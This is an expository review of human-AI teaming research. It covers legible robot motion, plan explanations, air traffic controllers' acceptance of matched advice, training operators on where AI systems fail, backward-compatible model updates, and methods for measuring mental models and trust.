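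People found HERB's legible movement at least as predictable as its straight one, which did not fit the pattern. The researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula needs a cost *C* that represents what the observer considers efficient, and for an unfamiliar machine there may be no single *C* that suits everyone.

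Exaggerating a movement also helps only up to a point. In a two-goal case like the pharmacy, the formula's score keeps improving however far the path swings out, but real observers eventually conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested seven limits on 297 people. Legibility rose up to a limit of 40 and then stopped improving. In a follow-up, people who saw only the first half of the movement were more confident about the goal at a limit of 40 than at 320, where more of them suspected that the robot was heading for neither object.

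The most legible path can also be less safe, which is a problem in high-stakes work. In one simulated example, the optimisation moved the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this made it easier to tell which of the two goals was intended. A designer would need to set a minimum clearance from obstacles and optimise for legibility only among paths that maintain it.

These were videos of short movements, and the viewers had nothing else to do. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), adds a task in which people physically worked with a robot, and found better performance and higher ratings of trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites similar benefits from other studies, but notes that researchers have hardly explored how legible motion affects the feedback people give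 robots. Legible motion's effect on an operator with other work to do is less certain. For robots that pass people in hallways, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes the effect. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the 2013 score to several observers at once and covers motion that hides its goal.

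### Correcting the operator's model of a plan

A robot's movement can reveal where it is going, but not why it chose an unusual way to get there. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system explain such choices by comparing the model it used for planning with the operator's presumed model. Each model includes the starting conditions, the goals, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. If the plan is the best one in the system's model but not in the operator's, the operator has a reason to question it. The system then looks for the smallest correction to the operator's model that makes the plan the best one there too.

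Suppose a robot chooses a plan because it is optimal in the robot's own model, meaning that no plan has a lower cost, but the plan is not optimal in the model the operator is presumed to have. An explanation corrects the operator's presumed model. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, and they look for the complete explanation that makes the fewest changes.

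A rescue robot taking an oxygen mask to a trapped worker might set off through the loading bay, although the operator's floor plan shows a shorter way along the main corridor.

| Route | Operator's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 minutes | Blocked by rubble |
| Basement passage | 4 minutes | Flooded |
| Loading bay | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| East stairs | 8 minutes | Collapsed |

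The robot's route through the loading bay looks two minutes too slow to the operator. If the robot reports only that rubble has blocked the corridor, the operator will expect it to use the basement, and the loading bay will still look a minute too slow. Reporting "Corridor blocked, basement flooded" is enough, because the loading bay is then the fastest route in the operator's model as well. The robot can leave out the stairs, which would have been slower anyway.

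A short explanation can stop working when the operator learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in its arm also makes it crouch. Telling the operator that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving explains why it does so. But if the operator later learns that it must also crouch, without knowing that tucking does this, they will expect a separate crouching step and wonder why it is missing. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that no later correction can undo. These are longer, and the software needed much more time to find them in most of the test problems.

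The researchers tested only the software, using artificial "human" models that they made by deleting parts of the robot's model. In some domains, the shortest explanations contained about a fifth of all the differences between the two models. But the search for them slowed sharply as the number of differences grew. On one problem, it took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. The shortest explanation is also not always the most useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that several explanations can be equally short, and that users value them differently.

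The method also assumes that the robot knows what the operator believes, which it would have to infer. And it changes the operator's model only to bring it closer to the robot's. If a crew has just cleared the corridor and told the operator by radio, "corridor blocked" accurately explains the robot's reasoning but is no longer true. An operator who accepts it will approve a slower route for a reason that seems sound but is out of date. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the operator to argue back and update the robot's model instead, and here the operator needs that option more than a better explanation. They also point out that if designers dropped the rule that corrections must agree with the robot's model, the same method could generate convincing lies.

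### Choosing the plan that the operator expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the operator. Researchers call this explicable planning, and it is the counterpart of predictable motion for whole plans. The plan π must reach the goal in the robot's model, and its cost in the operator's model *H* must be close to the minimum (*C*(π, *H*) ≈ *best*(*H*)). *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a score for explicability that depends on how far a plan is from the ones the operator expects.

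In the rescue example no such plan exists, because the robot cannot get through the corridor or the basement. Suppose it could climb over the rubble, and the corridor route would take 9 minutes. The operator would see the expected route and ask no questions, but the worker would wait four minutes longer for oxygen than if the robot used the loading bay. Using the loading bay and explaining why is clearly better, since the explanation takes only a few seconds. If the corridor took only ten seconds longer than the loading bay, and the operator were busy with two other robots, the expected route might be the better choice.

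An explicable plan also does not correct the operator's error. An operator who watches the robot go down the corridor will still believe the corridor is clear, and may send a stretcher team the same way.

### Advice that matches a controller's own habits

Air traffic controllers have to separate aircraft whose paths would bring them too close together, a situation they call a conflict. A conflict usually has several safe solutions, such as turning either aircraft left or right, and controllers differ in which they prefer. Carl Westin and his colleagues use the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a system's apparent way of solving problems and the operator's own.

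*Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2014) reports an experiment that Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes in detail. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved a set of simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed, and were offered solutions presented as coming from automation. Half the time the solution was actually a replay of the controller's own earlier one, and half the time it was a colleague's different but workable one.

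The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own (4.9 seconds against 5.9), and said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. This is fairly good evidence that familiar advice is easier to accept, but weaker evidence about whether the controllers were right to accept it. They also accepted advice more often in busy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%), and Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated it fully.

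Oddly, controllers had rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, but could not convincingly reproduce the main effect. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of matched advice and 12 of 18 pieces of unmatched advice, a difference that was not significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice regardless of origin, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

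The follow-up did find a plausible explanation for the rejections: whether a controller has an "own way" of resolving a conflict depends on how the solution is described. When the same conflict came up four times, seven of the 14 controllers steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one at least three times, and four steered it in front at least three times. But only three controllers turned the same aircraft to the right at least three times. Software that copied the exact turn might therefore miss what the controller did consistently.

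### The MAHALO experiments

MAHALO, a European project that ended in 2022, repeated the idea with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses results from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller received three kinds of advice about two conflicts. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice followed the habits of the participating controllers as a whole, and optimised advice ignored habits and aimed for safe separation with little detour. The researchers also varied whether the screen showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or both with a written explanation.

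If matching were generally helpful, personal advice should have come out ahead throughout. The controllers' ratings of how far they agreed with the advice show no such pattern:

| Simulation | Which advice received higher agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, above personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, above group |
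| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, above optimised |

Acceptance was similarly mixed. Response times differed in only one of the four cases, where Swedish controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. The amount of information on the screen had no significant main effect on any measure, and any trends were towards less favourable responses with more information.

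The personal advice probably did not match each controller's own style closely, so these results do not refute the earlier experiment. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, too few to train a stable model, so they built the personal models from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

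Separation may be the most important part of a controller's style. Controllers whose usual separation was close to that in the optimised advice tended to respond more favourably to the advice. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, these controllers typically left the proposed separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles. The researchers formed these groups after seeing the data, with only seven or nine people in each, so the pattern needs a new test. The pattern would explain why a fuller display sometimes lowered agreement, because the display showed the intended separation and controllers who preferred a different one could see that they disagreed.

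Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its solutions without inspecting them first, which seems sensible with a new system.

### When the expected solution is the worse one

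Another MAHALO paper, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, sorts AI systems by conformance and transparency. It labels a system that matches the operator's preferred solution without explaining why "It's doing the right thing, but I don't understand why". The label implies that the operator's solution is the right one. Often it will be, and Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that air traffic control lacks a clear standard for the best solution, so the controller may be the best judge. But they also accept that matched advice will sometimes reproduce human errors.

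Acceptance rates don't show this problem. Suppose that in each of 100 conflicts, an unfamiliar solution would save two minutes of flying compared with the controller's usual one. At the rates in the first experiment, controllers would accept the unfamiliar solution about 57 times and save 113 minutes. They would accept the usual solution 75 times but save no time.

Matched advice is also useless as a check on the controller's decisions. If a controller chooses badly in 5% of conflicts, a perfect imitation will recommend the same bad choice in each of those cases. An adviser that was wrong as often, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the controller's, would be wrong in only about 5% of those cases. The imitation may also do harm, because an unsure controller will take its agreement as a second opinion. Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can influence trust independently of how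 well they perform.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested first giving air traffic controllers a system whose advice closely matches their own solutions, then reducing the match as they come to trust it, so that it can gradually teach them better ones. They did not test this. Its weakness is that controllers would learn to trust a system that solves conflicts as they do, and then rely on one that doesn't. Unless someone tells them about the change, their trust will rest on an outdated mental model.

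The MAHALO researchers propose letting controllers set some preferences, such as the separation margin, while the system optimises the rest. They also want systems to explain why a proposed solution is better than the operator's preferred one, an approach close to model reconciliation. For example, the screen might show "Your usual right turn meets a third aircraft in four minutes". The controller can check that claim against the traffic and reject the advice if the claim is wrong. Controllers in the first experiment usually answered within about five seconds, so they would need to be able to read the reason in about that time.

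## How do operators learn an AI system and keep up when it changes?

Operators can learn about an AI system from a briefing, from practice with it, and from feedback on how its advice turned out. A briefing can cover facts that would take operators years to discover alone, such as what data the system uses and which rare cases it gets wrong. Practice shows them how the system behaves from moment to moment and how it responds to commands. Feedback lets them compare the system's record with their own, which they must do before they can judge when to overrule it.

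Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, call that last kind of knowledge "complementarity awareness", and distinguish it from knowing the domain and knowing how the AI processes information. In their example, an AI in a factory flags an anomaly because the temperature dropped suddenly and then slowly rose. An engineer who knows how the AI works can see that this pattern triggered the warning. The engineer also knows the factory, and so recognises that somebody probably opened a window in winter. Complementarity awareness gives them the confidence to dismiss the warning. The framework is a set of untested propositions, and Holstein and Satzger warn that feedback can create unwarranted confidence if the cases are few or unrepresentative.

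People may also learn from feedback how often a system fails without learning where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use a diagram-drawing AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

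### A document, a practice round or neither

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared a briefing with practice in a simulated surveillance mission. The participants were 60 students and faculty members, nearly all experienced video game players. Each flew one aircraft while a rule-based AI agent flew another. In each four-minute round, the pair had to classify targets on a map as neutral or hostile, and then identify the hostile targets' weapons. They could classify a target from a safe distance, but had to fly within a weapon's range to identify the weapon. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to have the agent identify the weapons.

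Participants could leave the agent in an automatic mode, set its priorities, or steer it directly. Everyone learned the game and the commands. Twenty people also read a six-page document about the agent's path planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses, and another 20 flew a practice round with the agent. The remaining 20 got neither. All 60 then flew four scored rounds.

Both the document and the practice round changed how people used the agent. The two prepared groups sent it after weapons more often and after targets less often than the control group did, especially in the first two rounds. The control group began to do the same later, so preparation mainly helped people reach a sensible strategy sooner. The document group also steered the agent directly more often and used automatic mode less. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to use automatic mode because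 they had watched it when nothing was at stake. Six people in the other two groups said they hesitated to use it because they didn't understand it and would not risk experimenting in a scored round.

| Preparation | Mean score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Neither | 1275 | 236 | 1.50 |

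The groups' mean scores were almost the same, and neither the spread of scores nor the quiz results differed significantly. The quiz had three questions about what the agent would do in different situations. If each question had two possible answers, as the descriptions suggest, the control group did no better than guessing. But three questions are very few for measuring a mental model. One question was whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map that had six more targets than any other. It would not, because its rule required at least seven more. Only 45% of the document group got this right, although their document covered the agent's decision rules. Most participants found the formulas behind those rules too complex to use during play.

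The scoring explains why a better strategy didn't produce better scores. A team earned 10 points for each target it identified, 5 for each weapon, 70 for each of the participant's 10 health points remaining, and 15 for each second left. It received the time bonus only if it had identified everything. Many people in the document group left the weapons entirely to the agent, which could not identify them all alone in four minutes, so they missed the bonus. But this strategy kept their own aircraft safe and typically earned them about 1,300 points, with 600 for the targets and 700 for full health.

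To do better, the document group would have had to go after some weapons themselves. This was risky because each health point lost cancelled out nearly five seconds saved. The best players earned both bonuses, but many others lost more from damage than they gained by finishing early. The practice group took more of these risks, and its scores varied more but averaged about the same as the document group's. The document group had correctly learned that the agent could survive more damage, but relied on it too heavily.

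The document may have helped more than these averages suggest. Eight of its readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply it, and their group had the highest scores in the final round. A study with 20 people in each group could also easily miss a modest benefit. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation, though they did not test the combination.

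### What pathologists asked to know

In interviews afterwards, 23 of the 60 participants said it was valuable to know how the agent made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Pathologists had asked for similar information in *Hello AI* (2019), for which Carrie Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 of them before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the AI was good and bad at, what its developers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to grade cancers severely or leniently. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

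*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a team tried to write training material for pathologists, the developers could not immediately answer some of the pathologists' questions. For example, pathologists wanted to know how well the AI handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled which samples were crushed. Individual engineers knew about odd errors, such as the AI marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, but nobody had collected them in one place. Accuracy figures did not tell pathologists when to follow the AI, because they didn't know how its performance compared with their own on each type of case.

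The team therefore compared the AI with general pathologists and found it particularly good at telling grade group 1 cancers from the more severe grade group 2. They turned this into a rule that a pathologist who is unsure between the two should carefully consider the AI's answer if it is grade group 1, to avoid overgrading. Pathologists can easily tell when the rule applies because it depends on their own doubt.

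Twenty pathologists read the material and then reviewed biopsies over eight weeks, with and without the AI. They received a short summary of the material every week. Of the 17 who completed the final survey, nine mentioned the rule. With the AI's help, these nine graded 78% of cases correctly, against 72% for the other eight. Without the AI, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%). Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, so it does not show that the rule caused the improvement. More attentive pathologists may have both remembered the rule and used the AI better. Still, nearly half of the 17 did not mention the most useful sentence in the material, despite the weekly summaries.

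### Finding and teaching the regions where a model fails

Cai's team had to work out its rule by hand. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that finds such rules and teaches them. They tested it on a task in which people look at a blurred road photograph and say whether it contains a traffic light. The software finds the rules in four steps:

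1. It starts from a record of how people answer alone and when they use the AI's answer, before any training.
2. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs are close together in a mathematical space.
3. An algorithm searches this space for regions where people would gain most by changing their habits. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and most of its photographs must call for the same advice, either to use the AI or to ignore it.
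4. A language model describes the region. The algorithm then finds a photograph outside the region that fits the description and one inside that fits it poorly, and the language model revises the description to account for both.

The third step considers how people already use the AI as well as where it makes errors. Suppose that people answer correctly on 70 of 100 photographs of motorways at night, and the AI on 85. A rule to use the AI on these photographs would gain 15 correct answers if people usually ignore it there, but none if they already use it.

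The fourth step matters because first descriptions are often too broad. In one example, the language model described a region as motorways at night but omitted that they were empty, because the captions included cars only when they were present. A counterexample from a busy city street corrected this. In an earlier version of the training, people had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately.

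Each lesson covers one region. The trainee sees a photograph with the AI's answer, gives their own answer, and learns whether each answer was right. The software then shows the region's description and the advice, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more photographs from it. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong.

With 50 people in each condition, trained people using the AI were right 82.6% of the time, and untrained people using it were right 77.2% of the time. The AI alone scored 79.0%. Showing the advice on screen during the task did not help further, as people who had both the training and the on-screen advice scored 79.9% and took longer. Adding reminders may therefore not make up for forgotten training.

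All participants, including the untrained ones, also saw a card with general facts about the AI. A common problem with such facts is that people can't tell which ones apply. According to the card for the traffic light task, for example, the AI was right on 86% of photographs without traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. Someone who can't tell whether there is a traffic light doesn't know which figure to use. The figure for photographs without cars (83%) is more useful, because people can often see whether there are cars.

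The same training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from a language model (74.4% with training, 75.0% without). Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They use two measures to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the ratio of wrong to right answers among those that fit the pattern.

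The early-warning tool on the hypothetical ward makes 102 errors in 1,000 patient-nights (98 false alarms and 4 misses). If 34 of these errors concern patients who recently had surgery, and the tool is right about such patients on 68 other patient-nights, the pattern "recent surgery" has a coverage of 34 ÷ 102 = 33% and an error ratio of 34 ÷ 68 = 0.5, so the tool is wrong about these patients one time in three. A broader pattern such as "seriously ill patients" might cover more of the errors, but it would also include many patients about whom the tool is right.

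Stringham and colleagues found that models have error patterns worth teaching, though a better model may have fewer of them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five types of problem with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had only one such type, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Someone who had learned that pattern would still be unprepared for nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are now old, but teaching people where a model fails probably gets harder as models improve and their remaining errors become more scattered.

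Automatic discovery worked less well. When the researchers already knew which patterns existed, the method of Mozannar and colleagues did not recover them accurately, although asking a language model to describe the wrong answers came close. Stringham and colleagues also judged the teaching in a different way, by asking people to predict when the model would fail. Teaching improved these predictions even though it had not improved the accuracy of the final answers. A person may rightly suspect that the AI has got an algebra problem wrong and still be unable to solve it. This knowledge would be more useful on a hospital ward, because a nurse who doubts a score can take new readings or call a doctor.

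### Rehearsing with an AI that makes mistakes

In a simulation, an instructor can show a nurse several cases of an early-warning tool missing a patient in one afternoon, when the nurse might otherwise wait months to see one. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) proposes adding AI systems to the simulations in which clinical teams already train. The instructor would first brief the team on the AI's role and known limits. During the scenario, the AI would sometimes be wrong, so that clinicians could practise overriding it without harming a patient. Afterwards, the team would discuss how they had responded to the wrong advice. Clinicians would also practise asking the AI for information that only it has, since they may never receive it otherwise.

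For simulation training to work, the simulated AI must have the same delays, ways of expressing uncertainty and types of failure as the real one. Otherwise, what clinicians learn about when the AI makes errors won't apply to the system they use.

Staged failures can also distort trust. If the early-warning tool misses a deteriorating patient in three out of ten scenarios, nurses may treat it as far less reliable than it is. Holstein and Satzger describe this problem of unrepresentative feedback. Instructors could reduce it by giving the tool's real miss rate in the debriefing and by including scenarios in which overriding the tool is a mistake.

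No results support the proposal yet. Existing scales for rating teamwork in simulations measure how people work with one another, not how well a clinician decides whether to override an AI. Shaikh and Eppich therefore call for new scales and for studies that follow trainees into practice. Increased trust would be a poor measure of whether such training works. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, coordination training raised trust, but the teams that received it did not outperform those given the control training.

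### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

When a developer updates a system, some of what operators have learned in training may become false, even if the new version is better.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older software still works with it. For an AI that advises people, they replace the older software with the operator's mental model, and an update is compatible if the new version is still right in every case where the old version was right and the operator trusted it.

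In one example, an AI predicts which patients will need to return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, a doctor learns to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version, which raises accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes errors on elderly patients. To work out the effect on 1,000 patients, we can add some invented details. Suppose the old version made all its errors on younger patients, so the doctor double-checks those predictions and catches 80% of the errors. Suppose also that the new version makes all its errors on elderly patients.

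| Situation | AI errors on elderly patients | AI errors on younger patients | Errors the doctor does not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| New version, doctor unaware of the change | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New version, doctor now double-checks elderly patients | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| A compatible update with the same accuracy | 0 | 20 | 4 |

After the update the AI makes 30 fewer errors, but twice as many get past the doctor.

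Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility with a score:

*C* = number of cases that both versions get right ÷ number of cases that the old version gets right

For the new version in the example, *C* = 930 ÷ 950 = 97.9%, compared with 100% for the compatible update. The score counts all cases equally because a developer with many users seldom knows which cases each user trusts the AI to handle. All 20 new errors are in cases that the doctor doesn't check, even though a score of 97.9% looks reassuring. A hospital would need to know where the new errors are as well as how many there are.

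In a test of this idea, workers played 150 rounds of the assembly-line game with its AI, Marvin. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible. Marvin might, for example, be wrong about all blue squares before the update and only about small blue squares after it. For others, Marvin started to make errors on objects it had previously got right. The compatible update improved the team's performance. Teams given the incompatible update did worse than those that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to learn a new error boundary. Performance settled again as they learned it, but relearning could take far longer in work where failures are rare.

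Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model was more accurate in every case, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Real updates are probably less disruptive, since few developers would release a model trained on only 200 examples.

The proposed remedy is to change what the new version is trained to minimise. The usual measure is a loss *L*, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

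*L*c = *L* + λ × *D*

*D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right, and 0 if it got it wrong. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much compatibility matters. With λ = 2, a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong, so training strongly favors keeping those cases right. In all three datasets, developers could achieve roughly the first half of the possible gain in compatibility without losing much accuracy. Beyond that, further gains reduced accuracy more. Training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because the new version tends to copy the old one's mistakes.

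A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), fits the penalty to individual users to get a better trade-off, though the improvement varied widely between users. On a ward, two nurses might then have versions of the tool with different error boundaries, so what one told the other at handover about the tool's weaknesses might be wrong for the other's version.

### What operators need to hear after an update

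In the readmission example, announcing that accuracy had risen from 95% to 98% might make matters worse, because it gives the doctor a reason to trust the AI more, including with elderly patients. Telling the doctor to start double-checking elderly patients, because the AI now makes mistakes about them, would reduce the errors that get through from 20 to 4.

A developer can prepare such a notice by running both versions on the same past cases and noting where they differ. The notice should start with new errors in cases where operators rely on the system, because nobody is watching for them. Operators also need to know which old errors are gone, or they will keep overriding advice that is now correct.

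Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining people will always be practical. Developers may release updates too often for busy experts to keep up, a single update can change the error boundary in many places, and it is often impossible to summarise the changes in understandable terms. Without a usable summary, the penalty is the better option, and a developer could also release fewer, larger updates. Software that finds failure regions might help write the summary, but given the results of Stringham and colleagues, somebody should check its descriptions before operators see them.

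A written notice may not be enough when a change is dangerous. Boeing told airlines about MCAS four months before the second 737 MAX crash, and the pathologists received their summary every week. Before using a new version on real patients or aircraft, operators should practise on some cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

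## How are shared mental models and appropriate trust measured?

A hospital that retrains its nurses after an AI system is updated needs to find out whether they understand the new version. Researchers cannot observe mental models or trust directly, so they infer both from what people say and do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, following Norman, points out that the result is a model of the person's mental model. Even a perfect model of this kind could not show that trust is appropriate, because that also depends on how well the system performs.

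### Asking people to predict the system

The most direct method is to describe a case and ask the operator what the system will do, as Bowers and colleagues did in the short quiz they gave their players.

The choice of cases matters a great deal. The early-warning tool on the hypothetical ward alerts on 114 of 1,000 patient-nights, so a nurse who always predicted "no alert" would be right 89% of the time without understanding the tool. A better test uses cases in which a common false belief leads to a different prediction. Suppose a patient had normal readings at midnight and turned grey at three, but nobody has entered new readings since midnight. A nurse who believes the tool monitors patients continuously will predict an alert, while one who knows that the score comes from entered readings will predict no alert.

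Researchers also need to ask operators whether the system will be right. A nurse may correctly predict that a fast pulse will set off the tool and still not know whether the patient is in danger. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a study by Kelly and colleagues in which people overestimated their AI teammates and expected an AI that was good at one type of problem to be good at others. Even with repeated feedback, they did not fully learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A single question about overall accuracy would have revealed only the overestimate.

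Some researchers infer the mental model from performance instead, as Bansal and colleagues did in the assembly-line game. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can learn about players' mental models from records of play as well as from what players say about those models. Inferring the model from performance was fairly safe in the assembly-line game, because workers could only score well by learning when Marvin was wrong. It is less safe on a ward, where a nurse with a poor mental model of the tool may still do well by being good at examining patients.

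Any set of questions covers only what the researcher thought to ask, and the questions can change the operator's mental model. For example, asking how trustworthy an AI is may make an operator more sceptical of it. If a hospital tests the same nurses before and after training, some of the improvement may come from the first test.

### Concept maps and Pathfinder networks

Researchers most often use concept maps to compare team members' mental models. The researcher lists the main concepts in the work, and each person links the ones that belong together. Alternatively, each person rates how closely each pair of concepts is related, and an algorithm called Pathfinder keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of other links connects them more closely. The list has to be short for this method, because ten concepts make 45 pairs to rate and twenty make 190.

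The similarity of two maps is the share of all the different links in them that appear on both, and a map's accuracy is its similarity to an expert's map. Suppose a nurse links the patient's condition to the score, the recorded readings to the score, and the score to the alert. An expert links the patient's condition and the time of entry to the recorded readings, the readings to the score, and the score to the alert. The two maps contain five different links, and two of these appear on both, so the nurse's map is 40% accurate. If a doctor draws the same map as the nurse, their maps are 100% similar, but each is 40% accurate.

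Here the map shows the nurse's error, a direct link between the patient's condition and the score. But a link shows only that the nurse thinks two things are related, not how. Two nurses may both link "recent surgery" to "reliability of the score", even though one knows that the tool does badly with these patients and the other believes that it does well. Their maps are identical, but only the first nurse will double-check those patients.

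Plain similarity is also a poor measure for teams whose members have different jobs. Cooke and her colleagues proposed testing members on their own roles or on one another's, or checking that at least one member knows each important fact. In the two-seat fighter, asking the flight officer how the radar works would test knowledge of the officer's own role, while asking the pilot when the radar scope lacks flight information would test knowledge of the other seat. Cooke found that teams often learned more about one another's roles over time, and that this was associated with better performance. These measures seem better suited to an operator and an AI than similarity does, though researchers have used them less.

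### Pausing the task

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures what an operator knows at a given moment. The researcher stops a simulation, hides the displays, asks questions and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. On a simulated ward, the researcher might ask how fast the patient in bed four was breathing at the last reading, whether the patient is getting worse, and whether the AI tool will give an alert within the hour.

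SAGAT objectively measures what the nurse knows about the current situation, but not the background knowledge the nurse uses to interpret it. A nurse who doesn't know that the readings are four hours old may believe that the tool updates them, or may not have looked at the time. Training would help correct the mistaken belief, while a clearer display would help the nurse notice the time. To find out which problem it is, the researcher has to ask the nurse how the tool gets its readings. Researchers also have to pause the task to use SAGAT, which rules out real patients and aircraft in flight.

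### Trust questionnaires

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found 30 measures of trust in use. The most common were scales that researchers had made themselves or gave no source for, often with a single question such as how much the participant trusted the system. Among questionnaires with a source, the most common was the 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000).

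People who complete the checklist rate how much they agree with positive statements about the system, such as that it is reliable, and negative ones, such as that it is deceptive. To calculate a single score, the researcher reverses the negative items, so that on a seven-point scale a 6 for "deceptive" becomes a 2. This method treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although some researchers think a person can have both at once. A nurse who trusts the tool's alerts but distrusts the absence of an alert might get a middling score that reflects neither attitude.

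A questionnaire can measure trust as an attitude, which behaviour alone cannot do. But researchers can't tell whether an average score of 5.5 out of 7 is appropriate, because the score doesn't correspond to a level of reliability. A new display that raises the average to 6 is an improvement only if trust was too low before. Asking nurses how many of the next 100 alerts will be real would be more informative, because their answers could be compared with the correct figure, which is about 14 on this ward. Researchers could also ask for separate ratings for patients with hourly and six-hourly readings, to test the resolution of the nurses' trust.

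The checklist is long enough that people usually complete it only after a block of trials or at the end, so it can miss changes in trust along the way. A quicker method is to ask at short intervals whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Another short scale measures both operators' trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability. This helps explain some reliance that otherwise looks odd, because an operator may hand a task to a system they barely trust if they trust themselves even less.

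Results are hard to compare when researchers mean different things by trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reports that experimenters often don't define it, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many questionnaires mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention. Heart rate and skin conductance don't depend on how questions are worded, but Kohn and colleagues list both as indicators of perceived risk as well as trust, so a nurse's heart may be beating faster because of the patient rather than the AI system.

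### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes ask team members to rate how well they understand each other. These ratings, known as perceived mutual understanding, have correlated with team performance, so they have some value. However, performance may influence the ratings, since a team that has just done well may conclude that its members understood each other.

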